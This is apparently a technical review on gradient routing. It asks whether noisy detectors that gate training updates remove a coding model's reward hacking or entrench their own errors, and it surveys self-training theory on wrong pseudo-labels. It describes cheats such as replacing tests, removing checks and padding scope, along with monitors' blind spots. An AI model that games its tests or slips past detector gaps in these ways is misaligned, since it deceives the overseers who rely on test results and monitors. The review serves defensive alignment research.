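# Do noisy detectors that gate training updates localize misbehavior or entrench their own errors?

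## Gating training updates with an imperfect detector

Gradient routing is a method of training neural networks in which the developer chooses which part of the network each training example can change. Its main proposed use in AI safety is to remove what a network learns from unwanted examples. A detector, which can be any classifier, keyword rule or monitor, flags these examples so that they change only one part of the network, and the developer deletes that part after training. If the detector misses an unwanted example, that example can change the whole network. If it flags a harmless one by mistake, the example can change only the part that will be deleted. It is an open question whether further training repairs these mistakes or makes them permanent.

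### Three uses of a detector

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. For each training example, a loss function measures how bad the network's output was. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes the gradient, which describes how much the loss would change if any one parameter moved slightly. A gradient update moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task and receives a reward for each. A common update makes attempts more likely if they scored above the average for the same prompt and less likely if they scored below it.

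The example throughout is a coding model that sometimes cheats on its tests. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on an arithmetic puzzle in which it must combine given integers, using each once, into an expression that equals a target. The model returns both a solution and the test that checks it, and it earns full reward if the solution passes that test. It can therefore cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the check that each integer appears only once, or swapping in an easier problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. The detector in this experiment flags every replaced test and no other cheat.

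A developer can put that detector to use in three ways.

- **Discard the flagged attempts.** They produce no update. A missed cheat still trains the model exactly as an honest solution would.
- **Penalize them.** Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, do this with a detector for coding agents that delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug. Here a missed cheat keeps its full reward and gains by comparison. Suppose that four attempts at one puzzle are an honest failure with reward 0 and an honest solution, a replaced test and a removed check with reward 1 each. The average is 0.75, so the removed check stands 0.25 above it. A penalty of 1 on the replaced test lowers the average to 0.5, and the removed check now stands 0.5 above it.
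- **Restrict where the model learns from them.** The flagged attempt keeps its reward, but its update reaches only the parameters that the developer plans to delete.

### How gradient routing works

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, define the method as a change to backpropagation. One can draw a network's computation as a graph, with an edge wherever the output of a node $v$ feeds into another node $u$. Ordinary backpropagation finds the derivative of the loss with respect to $v$ by summing over all the nodes that $v$ feeds. Gradient routing puts an extra weight, the mask, into each term of that sum:

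$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u\,\in\,\mathrm{child}(v)}\alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}\;\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial u}\;\frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $z_i$ is the $i$-th training example, and $\alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}$ is the mask for that example on the edge from $v$ to $u$. The tilde marks derivatives that masks may have altered. If every mask is 1, the formula is the usual chain rule. A mask of 0 blocks the learning signal along that edge for that example. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the signal, and negative values reverse it. The masks act only in the backward pass, so they don't change how the network computes its output.

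In one demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. Images of the digits 0 to 4 could train only one half of the 32 numbers, and images of 5 to 9 could train only the other half.

For removal, Cloud and colleagues use a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate. The developer adds neurons to the network, routes the updates from flagged data toward them during training, and deletes them at the end, a step called ablation. The parameters meant for deletion are called the forget parameters, and the rest are the retain parameters. In their experiments with small language models, the detector was a keyword rule that flagged any children's story containing words such as "forest" or "tree". After ablation, they trained the model for a few more steps on wanted stories to repair the damage.

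Later versions differ in where the mask sits. Cloud and colleagues masked activations, the intermediate outputs of selected layers. This also cuts the path by which the error reaches earlier layers, and it lets flagged examples change some of the retain parameters anyway. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead compute every gradient as usual and then set those of the retain parameters to zero. With $\theta_F$ for the forget parameters, $\theta_R$ for the retain parameters and $\eta$ for the step size, their rule for a flagged example in its simplest form is

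$$\theta_F \leftarrow \theta_F-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_F}L,\qquad \theta_R \leftarrow \theta_R .$$

For an example without a flag both sets move:

$$\theta_F \leftarrow \theta_F-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_F}L,\qquad \theta_R \leftarrow \theta_R-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_R}L .$$

A missed cheat falls under the second rule. The mask doesn't stop it from updating the retain parameters, so the outcome depends on how large and effective its two updates are. The absorption hypothesis is that most of the learning from missed examples goes to the forget parameters, because those already hold the relevant features. Absorption requires both sets of parameters to run on every missed example, which they do in gradient routing but not in older modular designs that send each example through only one expert subnetwork.

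The rule can be looser. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) train one removable module for each sensitive subject. Data from a sensitive subject always update that subject's module, and they also update the shared core with a set probability, 0.3 in an experiment on children's stories and 0.5 in one on scientific text and code. A higher probability makes the full model more competent in the subject but the removal less complete. Ward and colleagues keep the strict mask and double the gradient that the forget parameters receive from flagged attempts.

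Most versions include anchor updates, which are training steps on trusted data with the forget parameters switched off. Otherwise, the network that remains after ablation would never have been trained to work without those parameters. For the trusted data, Shilov and colleagues set aside a pool of examples that the detector classifies as wanted with high confidence, and Ward and colleagues used programming problems in which the model has no opportunity to cheat.

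### Counting a detector's mistakes

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, gives counts for a realistic detector. An agent built on a small language model had to match fictional orders to delivery records, and its visible score was the fraction of orders in its declared scope that it had marked complete. It could cheat by dropping difficult orders from the scope or by marking unfinished ones as complete. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, read the log of each episode and flagged suspected cheating. Leaving aside two ambiguous episodes, 58 remain:

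| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 9 | 5 (missed examples) | 14 |
| Honest | 1 (false alarm) | 43 | 44 |
| Total | 10 | 48 | 58 |

Recall is the share of unwanted examples that the detector flags, here 9 of 14, or 64%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are unwanted, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Raising one usually lowers the other. With one prompt, a smaller monitor in the same study caught 4 of the 14 cheats and flagged none of the 35 honest failures, while with another prompt it caught 13 cheats and flagged 20 of the honest failures.

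Precision also depends on how common the unwanted behavior is. Cheating made up 24% of these episodes, but Jiang and colleagues found shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts when the prompt did not encourage them. If 1% of episodes involved cheating, a detector that caught 64% of cheats and flagged one honest episode in 44 would have a precision of about 22%, so most of the episodes it sent to the forget parameters would be honest. Shilov and colleagues cite a real case from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. A classifier for hazardous biology had 98% recall but 44% precision, and filtering with it removed over 8% of the data.

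Stronger models have not solved the problem. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 68.55% recall and 54.84% precision on a benchmark for identifying the exact commands in which an agent cheated.

All of these figures depend on how "unwanted" is defined. Jiang and colleagues consider an agent that deletes one failing test and then fails another. If only successful cheating is labeled unwanted, this attempt counts as harmless, and a detector trained on such labels may learn to ignore it. They label the attempt itself as unwanted, which is the better choice for a detector that gates training because a failed attempt still exposes the network to the behavior.

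### Random errors and blind spots

Two detectors with the same recall can make very different mistakes. Suppose a model cheats in two ways, replacing tests and removing checks, and does both equally often. One detector might miss a random half of all cheats, while another might flag every replaced test and no removed checks. The second detector has a blind spot, a recognizable kind of unwanted example that it never flags.

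Statisticians make this distinction precise for data in which only some positive examples are labeled. Let $e(x)$ be the probability that an unwanted example with attributes $x$ is flagged. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) calls the labels "selected completely at random" if $e(x)$ equals the same constant $c$ for every unwanted example, in which case $c$ is the recall. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) adds the case in which $e(x)$ varies with the attributes, and holds that most real problems do not meet the simpler assumption. A blind spot is the extreme case, a recognizable region where $e(x)=0$. The framework excludes false alarms because it assumes that only positive examples can be labeled.

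Kezendirane's study contains a blind spot of this sort. In a separate set of scripted episodes, the agent raised its score by adding easy, unrequested orders and completing them. Gemini flagged none of 5 such episodes and then none of 25 new ones. It usually described the action correctly but did not classify it as manipulation, even when the prompt defined manipulation by its effect on the score. The smaller monitor flagged all 25, though its explanations referred to actions that had not happened. More often, detectors are just less accurate on some kinds of transcripts than on others. In *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that pools several collections of transcripts, the four strongest detectors were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two collections of long tool-use transcripts than on the other four.

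Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that when labels come from a rule or a weaker model, the errors don't come from outside noise, and the same inputs would get the same wrong labels on a second run. Even though a fixed detector's misses are repeatable in this way, they may or may not follow a feature that the network can learn, and this is what matters for gradient routing. If the misses are scattered, each missed cheat resembles cheats that the detector caught, and the forget parameters have already trained on those. If the misses all share a feature, the network can learn the missed kind as a separate skill. Experiments that hide flags at random therefore test an easier problem than most deployed detectors would pose.

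### Feedback through weights, labels and data

An early mistake can affect later training by three routes, and "correct" and "entrench" mean something different on each.

When gradient routing uses a fixed dataset, the detector usually stays fixed too, so unflagged examples remain unflagged throughout training. Only the weights change, and with them how each unflagged example's update is split between the forget and retain parameters. A miss is corrected in this setting if the forget parameters learn the missed example, because ablation then removes what was learned even though the label stayed wrong. The miss becomes entrenched if the retain parameters learn the unwanted behavior and continue to receive a large share of similar updates. With a false alarm, a strict mask prevents the flagged example from ever updating the retain parameters. They can learn the same content only from other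 examples, through unflagged data or anchor updates.

Self-training adds a feedback loop through the labels, because a model trains on pseudo-labels that it predicted itself. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) studies an image classifier that first trains for ten passes on a small labeled set. The classifier then predicts labels for the remaining images, trains on those predictions, and replaces them with new ones at the end of each pass. In this setting, correction means that right labels replace wrong ones. Entrenchment means that the network fits its own wrong predictions, grows more confident in them and resists later change, which Arazo and colleagues call confirmation bias. Lang and colleagues use "pseudolabel correction" for a simpler outcome, in which a student model ends up more accurate than the fixed labels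 it trained on.

Some detectors fall between these two cases. The one built by Jiang and colleagues reads the coding model's internal states as the model writes, so the detector's verdict on the same piece of code can change as training changes the model.

In reinforcement learning the data also change, because the model writes its own examples. A detector's recall can therefore change even when the detector does not. Suppose that 90% of cheats are replaced tests and 10% are removed checks. A detector that catches only replaced tests has 90% recall, but if training reverses the proportions, its recall falls to 10%. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. It gives conditions under which repeated retraining settles at a stable point, where a model's predictions are calibrated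 to the data that result from using it. Stability alone would not show that gating had worked, because a model that cheats only in undetected ways, paired with a detector that flags nothing, could be perfectly stable. Correction means that the model after ablation cheats in neither the detected nor the undetected ways. Entrenchment means that undetected cheats earn reward, become more frequent and so supply a growing share of the updates to the retain parameters. For this reason Ward and colleagues tolerate a little cheating in the anchor data when the dataset is fixed, but warn that in reinforcement learning it could lead to more cheating.

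The older literature on self-training is a natural but only partial guide to gradient routing. In both, what the network learns early from imperfect labels shapes what it does with the examples that the labels got wrong. In self-training, though, a pseudo-label is a target, so a wrong one pushes the output in the wrong direction. Lang and colleagues derive correction from this. Most wrongly labeled points have many correctly labeled neighbors, so a model that treats similar inputs alike cannot fit the mistakes without also making errors on the neighbors. In gradient routing, the detector's flag never enters the loss. When the network learns from a missed cheat, the loss is the same whether the forget or the retain parameters do the learning, so the wrong choice adds no error. Any correction has to come from the relative size and direction of the two updates, which the theory of self-training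 does not describe.

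## Theory of self-training with wrong pseudo-labels

A model trained on pseudo-labels is sometimes more accurate than the labels. Researchers call the source of the labels the teacher and the model trained on them the student. When the task is to recognize misbehavior, the teacher is the detector, its flags are the pseudo-labels, and the student is a second model that learns to predict whether an example is unwanted. Theorists have found several conditions under which the student corrects the detector's errors, and nearly all depend on how those errors are distributed across the examples.

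### Random errors average out

The easiest errors to correct are those that have nothing to do with the content of the example. Angluin and Laird (1987), in *Learning from Noisy Examples*, assume that each example starts with its correct label and that a noise process then flips the label with a fixed probability $\eta$, independently of all the others. Suppose that a candidate rule is wrong about a share $e$ of examples. It disagrees with a noisy label if the rule is wrong and the label is right, or if the rule is right and the noise has flipped the label. Its rate of disagreement is therefore

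$$e(1-\eta)+(1-e)\,\eta=\eta+(1-2\eta)\,e .$$

As long as $\eta$ is below one half, this rate rises with $e$, so the rule that disagrees least with the noisy labels is also the most accurate. If $\eta=0.3$, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of the labels and a rule with a 10% error rate disagrees with 34%. With enough data, the learner can distinguish the two rules. Angluin and Laird also show that finding the best rule can still be computationally intractable.

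Detectors rarely miss unwanted examples at the same rate at which they raise false alarms. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, allow the two rates to differ. Simply fitting the flags can then fail. If a detector has 40% recall and no false alarms, every unwanted example is more likely to go without a flag than to get one, and the most accurate prediction of the detector's output is that it never flags anything. Natarajan and colleagues repair this by changing the loss. Let $y=+1$ stand for a flag and $y=-1$ for no flag, let $\rho_{+1}$ be the probability of a miss and $\rho_{-1}$ that of a false alarm, and let $\ell(t,y)$ be the ordinary loss for a prediction $t$. The corrected loss is

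$$\tilde\ell(t,y)=\frac{(1-\rho_{-y})\,\ell(t,y)-\rho_{y}\,\ell(t,-y)}{1-\rho_{+1}-\rho_{-1}} .$$

This corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on the true label when averaged over the detector's random errors. The correction works whenever the two error rates sum to less than 1, as they do for the detector with 40% recall, but the developer has to know or estimate both rates. Labels "selected completely at random" are the special case in which $\rho_{-1}=0$.

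### Errors that depend on the example

The averaging argument breaks down if the detector makes the same error on every example of a certain kind. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure how much the noisy labels reveal about the true label at each point. With two classes, let $p(x)$ be the probability that an example with features $x$ is unwanted and $\tilde p(x)$ the probability that it carries a flag. Their relative signal strength is

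$$\mathcal M(x)=\max\left\{\frac{\tilde p(x)-\frac12}{p(x)-\frac12},\;0\right\}.$$

For an example that is certainly unwanted, the strength is 0.6 if the detector flags 80% of such examples and 0 if it flags none of them. Zhu and colleagues consider all problems in which the strength exceeds some value $\kappa$ except on a share $\epsilon$ of the data. They prove that no method that learns from $n$ noisy labels alone can guarantee an excess error below

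$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}+\Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt n}\right).$$

More data shrinks the second term but not the first, which is the error from guessing at random wherever the labels carry too little signal. If a blind spot covers 4% of all examples, the guaranteed error cannot fall below 2 percentage points, however large the dataset. Zhu and colleagues also show that fitting the noisy labels as if they were clean comes close to this limit, with $\epsilon$ in place of $\epsilon/2$. A more sophisticated training loss therefore helps little without further information.

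Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Their lower bound on the error is proportional to the average noise rate, and they infer that learning from noisy samples requires either some clean samples or strong assumptions about the data. The theorems on self-training rely on such assumptions, namely that the data have a structure, such as clusters, that lets correct labels spread to nearby examples.

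### An illustration with two clusters

A small calculation shows how self-training can correct a detector's errors, and the limits of that correction. Suppose each example has a single score, normally distributed around +1 for misbehavior and −1 for clean behavior. Both groups have standard deviation 0.5 and are equally large. A detector flags every example that scores above a threshold, initially 0.8. Each round of self-training moves the threshold to the midpoint between the mean score of the flagged examples and the mean score of the rest. In the first round these means are 1.28 and −0.62, so the threshold falls to 0.33.

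The last column of the table differs only in that one in ten examples in the cluster around −1 is misbehavior that looks exactly like clean behavior. These hidden examples make up 9.1% of all misbehavior.

| Round | Threshold | Misbehavior missed | Clean examples flagged | Misbehavior missed if some is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 34.5% | 0.02% | 40.4% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 9.0% | 0.4% | 17.2% |
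| 2 | 0.09 | 3.4% | 1.5% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 2.5% | 2.1% | 11.2% |
| Limit | 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 11.0% |

Without hidden misbehavior, the threshold approaches 0, the best possible position, and the share of missed examples falls to the optimum of 2.3%. Training uses no true labels after the start, so the improvement comes from the gap between the clusters, which is visible in the unlabeled data.

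With hidden misbehavior, the threshold follows the same path, because the procedure uses only the examples' positions, which have not changed. The final threshold misses 97.7% of the hidden misbehavior, and further rounds do not change this. Even if a second measurement could distinguish hidden misbehavior from clean behavior, the pseudo-labels would not lead the procedure to use that measurement.

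The equal size of the clusters also matters. If misbehavior makes up only 1% of the data, the threshold moves from 0.8 to 0.14, then to −0.18, and eventually settles near −0.95, almost in the center of the clean cluster. The midpoint rule then splits the large cluster instead of separating the small one from it. At that threshold, the detector catches nearly all visible misbehavior but also flags about 46% of the clean examples, so its precision is about 2%.

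### Correction through neighboring examples

The clusters in the illustration have a convenient shape. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, replace shape with a weaker requirement that they call expansion. Each example $x$ has a set of slightly altered versions $\mathcal B(x)$, such as a cropped image with small changes to its pixels. Two examples are neighbors if their sets overlap. Let $P_i$ be the distribution of examples within class $i$ and $\mathcal N(V)$ the set of all neighbors of examples in $V$. The class satisfies $(a,c)$-expansion if every set $V$ with $P_i(V)\le a$ has

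$$P_i(\mathcal N(V))\ \ge\ \min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}.$$

In other words, no small group of examples within the class is isolated from the rest. Wei and colleagues also assume the classes are separated, meaning the true label changes somewhere within $\mathcal B(x)$ for at most a small share $\mu$ of examples.

Their theorem on wrong pseudo-labels has two further conditions. The largest share of wrong pseudo-labels in any class, $\bar a$, must be below 1/3, and sets up to that size must expand by a factor $\bar c$ greater than 3. For a detector, the first condition means a recall above two thirds and a false-alarm rate below one third. The detector in Kezendirane's study that caught 9 of 14 cheats falls just short. The student must minimize a weighted sum of its disagreement with the pseudo-labels and its inconsistency, which is the share of examples whose predicted label changes under a small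 alteration. If $c$ is the smaller of $1/\bar a$ and $\bar c$, then

$$\text{student's error}\ \le\ \frac{2}{c-1}\,(\text{detector's error})+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu .$$

The guaranteed improvement depends strongly on $c$. Wei and colleagues give a mixture of Gaussian clusters that satisfies $(0.16,6)$-expansion. On this mixture, if the detector mislabels at most 16% of either class, the student's error is at most 0.4 times the detector's error plus $2.4\mu$. As $c$ falls toward 3, the factor of 0.4 rises toward 1 and the bound no longer guarantees improvement.

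The proof is a counting argument. By expansion, the examples that both the student and the detector get wrong have many neighbors in the same class that the detector labeled correctly. A consistent student gives neighbors the same label, so it also gets these neighbors wrong and disagrees with their pseudo-labels. If there are enough shared errors, copying them adds more disagreement than it avoids. The best student therefore corrects most of the detector's errors. The neighbors need not be in the training set, where examples usually lie far apart, because expansion only has to hold for the distribution the data come from. The result applies to a student trained on a finite sample if the student generalizes to that distribution.

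A blind spot can violate the expansion assumption. If removed checks are isolated from every other kind of cheating, the set of removed checks has no neighbors outside itself, so its expansion factor is 1. The theorem then gives no guarantee, even if removed checks are so rare that the detector's recall is excellent.

Rare misbehavior causes a second difficulty, because the theorem bounds the total error over both classes. Suppose 1% of examples are unwanted, and the detector misses 16% of them and flags one in 44 wanted examples. Its total error is about 2.4%, almost all of it from false alarms. With $c=6$ and $\mu=0$, the student's error is at most 0.96%. A student with no false alarms could satisfy this bound while missing 96% of the unwanted examples.

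Lang and colleagues work with assumptions closer to those of a keyword detector. The labels come from a fixed rule, the rule may give no label at all to some examples, and the student only has to agree with most of its neighbors' labels most of the time. Within one class, let $\alpha<1/2$ be the share of wrong pseudo-labels, $D$ the share of pseudo-labels with which the student disagrees, and $\nu$ the share of examples on which the student is not robust, meaning that it labels them differently from too many of their neighbors. The expansion condition now runs between two groups. Take any sufficiently large set of correctly labeled examples on which some possible student is right and robust. Its neighbors must make up a share of the mislabeled examples more than $c$ times as large as the set's own share of the correctly labeled ones. If the student also fits the labels reasonably well, its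 true error on that class is at most

$$\frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\nu+D+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac32c\right).$$

"Sufficiently large" means a share above some $q<\frac34(1-2\alpha)$, and "reasonably well" means that the student disagrees with the label or is not robust on at most $(1-\alpha+3c\alpha)/4$ of the class. For a fully robust student, the bound guarantees an improvement over the rule exactly when $D<\frac32c\alpha$.

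Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. Their rule labeled a review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative in the opposite case. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained network's sentence representations. The rule was wrong about 11% of the negative reviews that it labeled and 33% of the positive ones. For negative reviews, the measured expansion was 0.85, so the simplified condition requires the student's disagreement $D$ to be below 0.14. It was 0.12 in the worst of five runs, and the student's true error fell to 4%. For positive reviews, the expansion was only 0.50, so $D$ had to be below 0.25, but it was 0.29. The student's error was 35%, slightly worse than the rule's. The measured expansion would suggest this difference between the classes, but two classes are a very small test.

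The student's representation matters as much as the labeling rule. Lang and colleagues point out that a classifier based on word counts could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It would then reproduce the rule perfectly, including every error, and do no better than guessing on reviews with neither word.

Good performance on examples without any label is what Lang and colleagues call coverage expansion. They assume that unlabeled examples have enough neighbors among both the correctly and the wrongly labeled ones, in similar proportions. If $\nu_T$ is the share of unlabeled examples on which the student is not robust and $D+\nu_T<c(1-q-\alpha)$, then its error on the unlabeled examples is at most

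$$\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\right)\nu_T+\max\left(q,\ \frac{D-c\alpha}{c(1-2\alpha)}\right).$$

If a student corrects every wrong label, $D=\alpha$, and with $c=1$ the fraction on the right is zero. In the experiment, the student misclassified 16% of the negative reviews that the rule had not labeled and 29% of the positive ones.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) identifies the examples that provide these connections as overlap points, which contain both a pattern the weak model recognizes and one that only the strong model can learn. For the coding model, an attempt that both replaces a test and removes a check would be an overlap point. The detector flags it because of the replaced test, and the student can learn from it that removed checks are also suspicious. If the model never combines the two cheats, the student can't learn this from the flags.

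### How accurate the starting detector must be

The conditions above allow many wrong labels. But theorems about repeated self-training, in which the student relabels the data as it learns, assume a much more accurate initial detector.

Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, study two equally large clusters centered at $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ in $d$ dimensions. (Here $\mu$ is a position, not the overlap between classes.) The noise around each center has a single peak and is the same in all directions. The detector is a linear classifier. At each step it labels a new batch of examples, takes one gradient step on those labels, and rescales its weights to length 1. Frei and colleagues prove that if its initial error is at most

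$$C_{\rm err}=\frac{R^2}{72\,C_\ell\,U'},$$

then about $d/\varepsilon^2$ unlabeled examples, up to logarithmic factors, bring it within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible error. The constant $C_\ell$ is 1 for the exponential loss and 2 for the logistic loss. The other two constants describe the noise, whose density in any two-dimensional projection must be at least $1/U'$ up to a distance $R$ from the center.

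The proof tracks the angle $\theta$ between the classifier's weights and $\mu$. Correctly labeled examples pull the weights toward $\mu$, and mislabeled ones push them away. If the error is below the threshold, the net pull is at least proportional to $\sin^2\theta$, so each step reduces the angle when it is large, and the error stays below the threshold.

The threshold is very strict. For standard Gaussian noise, $R^2/U'$ can be at most about 0.117, so $C_{\rm err}$ is at most 0.16%. The theorem requires even the best classifier to be this accurate, so it applies only if the centers are almost six standard deviations apart. It doesn't cover the two clusters in the illustration, which are four standard deviations apart and have a minimum error of 2.3%. Yet self-training succeeded there from a total error of 17%. The threshold is therefore a requirement of the proof and a poor estimate of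 where self-training starts to fail.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, start from a detector with a systematic bias. Their linear classifier uses some features $x_1$ that really determine the label and some features $x_2$ that were only correlated with it in the original training data. In the new, unlabeled data, $x_2$ is Gaussian noise that is independent of the label. A monitor that learned to associate long transcripts with cheating would have this problem if length and cheating were unrelated in later data. Chen and colleagues prove that self-training reduces the weight on $x_2$ to at most $\epsilon$ within a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$, provided that three things hold:

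- the real features form well-separated clusters without sharp peaks or gaps in their density;
- the starting classifier puts at least half of its unit length on the real features, and its predictions vary little with the spurious ones;
- its initial loss on the unlabeled data is small.

Self-training lowers the loss by making predictions more confident. For an example far from the decision boundary, random variation from $x_2$ raises the loss on average, because a push toward the boundary raises it by more than an equal push away lowers it. Dropping $x_2$ therefore reduces the loss. For an example right on the boundary, a push in either direction adds confidence and lowers the loss, so self-training increases the weight on $x_2$. The outcome depends on which kind of example dominates training. Even a low initial loss doesn't guarantee that self-training will drop $x_2$, because if most examples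 are already so confident that they have almost no gradient, a few uncertain ones can determine the updates.

In a simpler case, where the real feature is a single number with one Gaussian cluster per class, Chen and colleagues prove that self-training converges to the best classifier if the starting error is below an explicit bound, which is never more than about 0.8%. They also trained a small network on colored images of handwritten digits, then self-trained it on images with random colors. Self-training raised accuracy from 82% to 91% when color matched the digit in 95% of the original training images, but lowered it from 72% to 67% when color matched in 97%.

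| Result | Initial error that the guarantee allows | Pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Below 1/3 in each class | Fixed |
| Lang and colleagues | Below 1/2 in each class | Fixed, and some may be absent |
| Frei and colleagues, Gaussian clusters | At most about 0.16% in total | Renewed at every step |
| Chen and colleagues, Gaussian clusters | At most about 0.8% in total | Renewed at every step |

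The figures aren't directly comparable, since the results with looser thresholds assume expansion instead. The kind of bias also matters. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, self-training can remove a systematic error because the feature behind it has become useless. A detector that recognizes only replaced tests relies on a feature that does indicate cheating, so self-training has no useless feature to remove. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), part of the guarantee that the student improves on its teacher holds if groups of examples appear in the same proportions in the teacher's labeled data and the student's unlabeled data.

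### Recent results on which errors a student inherits

Theoretical work since 2025 has concentrated on simple models in which one can calculate the student's error exactly. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a two-layer image network that learns from the labels of a linear one. When data are abundant, the two-layer network corrects wrong labels early in training, but longer training can undo part of the gain.

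Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, find a similar pattern over repeated rounds of linear regression. The first model learns from noisy labels, and every later one learns from the predictions of its predecessor on new inputs. Each model has more parameters than training examples, so it retains only part of what its predecessor knew. Random errors point in all directions and fade quickly. The true signal fades too, but more slowly if the data vary strongly along its direction. After $t$ rounds the error from the lost signal is

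$$r^2s\left(1-\left(\frac{s}{s+\tau}\right)^{t+1}\right)^2,$$

where $r^2$ is the strength of the signal, $s$ is the variance of the data along its direction relative to other directions, and $\tau$ is the number of parameters per training example minus 1. For instance, with $s=25$, $\tau=1$, and both the signal strength and the noise variance equal to 1, their formulas give total errors of 1.07 at the start, then 0.69, 0.62, 0.71 and 0.91 over four rounds. Two rounds would be best here. Wu and colleagues propose a way to estimate the best stopping point from the data.

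A student's gain also depends on what prevents it from copying its teacher. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study networks in which only the last layer learns. For simple targets, they find that the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's error, so halving the teacher's error would cut the student's to a quarter. With other targets or stopping times, the gain is smaller or absent. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) observes that earlier explanations give the student some advantage over the teacher, such as greater capacity, stronger regularization or early stopping. It instead considers a student with the same capacity that trains to convergence on a limited number of labeled inputs. The shortage of labels confines the student to a small subspace,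 so it cannot reproduce the teacher exactly.

Such limits filter out errors that look like noise, but they cannot supply what the teacher lacks. In *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a student suppresses its teacher's high variance along minor directions of the data. However, if the teacher's features cannot express part of the true signal, as with a blind spot, this limits the student, which discards information it could otherwise have learned.

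*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) makes the distinction exact for linear students that learn from one or more imperfect teachers. The student inherits in full any teacher error that follows a feature it can represent, and filters out the rest. Contrary to the usual intuition, a more capable student can therefore inherit more error. Two groups of teachers with the same average squared error of 5 can also produce students with errors of 3 and 6, depending on how much of the teachers' error the students can represent.

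Li and Cai also prove that it is not always possible to tell from unlabeled data which of the two has happened. They construct two cases with the same inputs and teacher outputs but different true labels. Training on a given teacher's labels reduces the squared error by 3 in one case and increases it by 1 in the other. Without clean labels, any method must misjudge at least one of these cases at least half the time, even with unlimited unlabeled data. A limited number of clean labels can be enough to tell them apart. For choosing among $m$ teachers, the number required depends on at most $m-1$ unresolved directions, not on the size of the student's representation.

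### Which assumptions carry over to gating

These theorems are about the accuracy of predicted labels, and only some of their assumptions make sense for gradient routing, which is about where a network stores what it learns.

The assumptions about neighbors carry over best, because they describe the data and the network's representation rather than how the labels are used. In both settings, a missed cheat that resembles many flagged cheats is a good candidate for correction, but neighbors do not help correct an isolated kind of cheating. Coverage expansion is the closest parallel, since a missing flag does not label an example as wanted.

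The effect between neighboring examples does not apply to a detector that only gates updates, because Wei and colleagues rely on a penalty for disagreeing with the pseudo-labels and such a detector imposes none. Their theorem also describes the best solution to an optimization problem, regardless of how training reaches it, whereas the outcome of gradient routing depends on the course of training.

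The thresholds on initial error don't transfer either. Frei and colleagues and Chen and colleagues let the classifier relabel its data at every step, whereas a fixed detector in the two-cluster illustration would stay at 0.8 and miss 34% of misbehavior in every round. Wei and colleagues keep the labels fixed, but their requirement that recall exceed two thirds comes from the counting argument, so it is not a minimum for gradient routing. Frei and colleagues and Chen and colleagues also assume that the classes are equally common, and all four theorems assume that training does not change the data. Reward hacking in reinforcement learning can violate both assumptions.

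The negative results for self-training apply to gating with little change. If the detector never flags some kind of cheating, the flags contain no evidence that the behavior is cheating, whether they are used as labels or as gates. Anchor updates do not provide that evidence either, because they leave the unflagged examples unexamined. To find a blind spot, a developer would have to check a sample of unflagged examples another way.

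A developer can still use the theorems directly by training a student on the detector's flags, then using the student as a second detector whose flags control the updates. In the two-cluster illustration, this would reduce misses from 34% to about 2% but raise false alarms from almost none to about 2%. It would not change the hidden misbehavior.

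## Experiments on networks trained with noisy or self-made labels

In experiments, the same network trained on the same labels can first correct many errors and later copy them.

### Clean patterns first, wrong labels later

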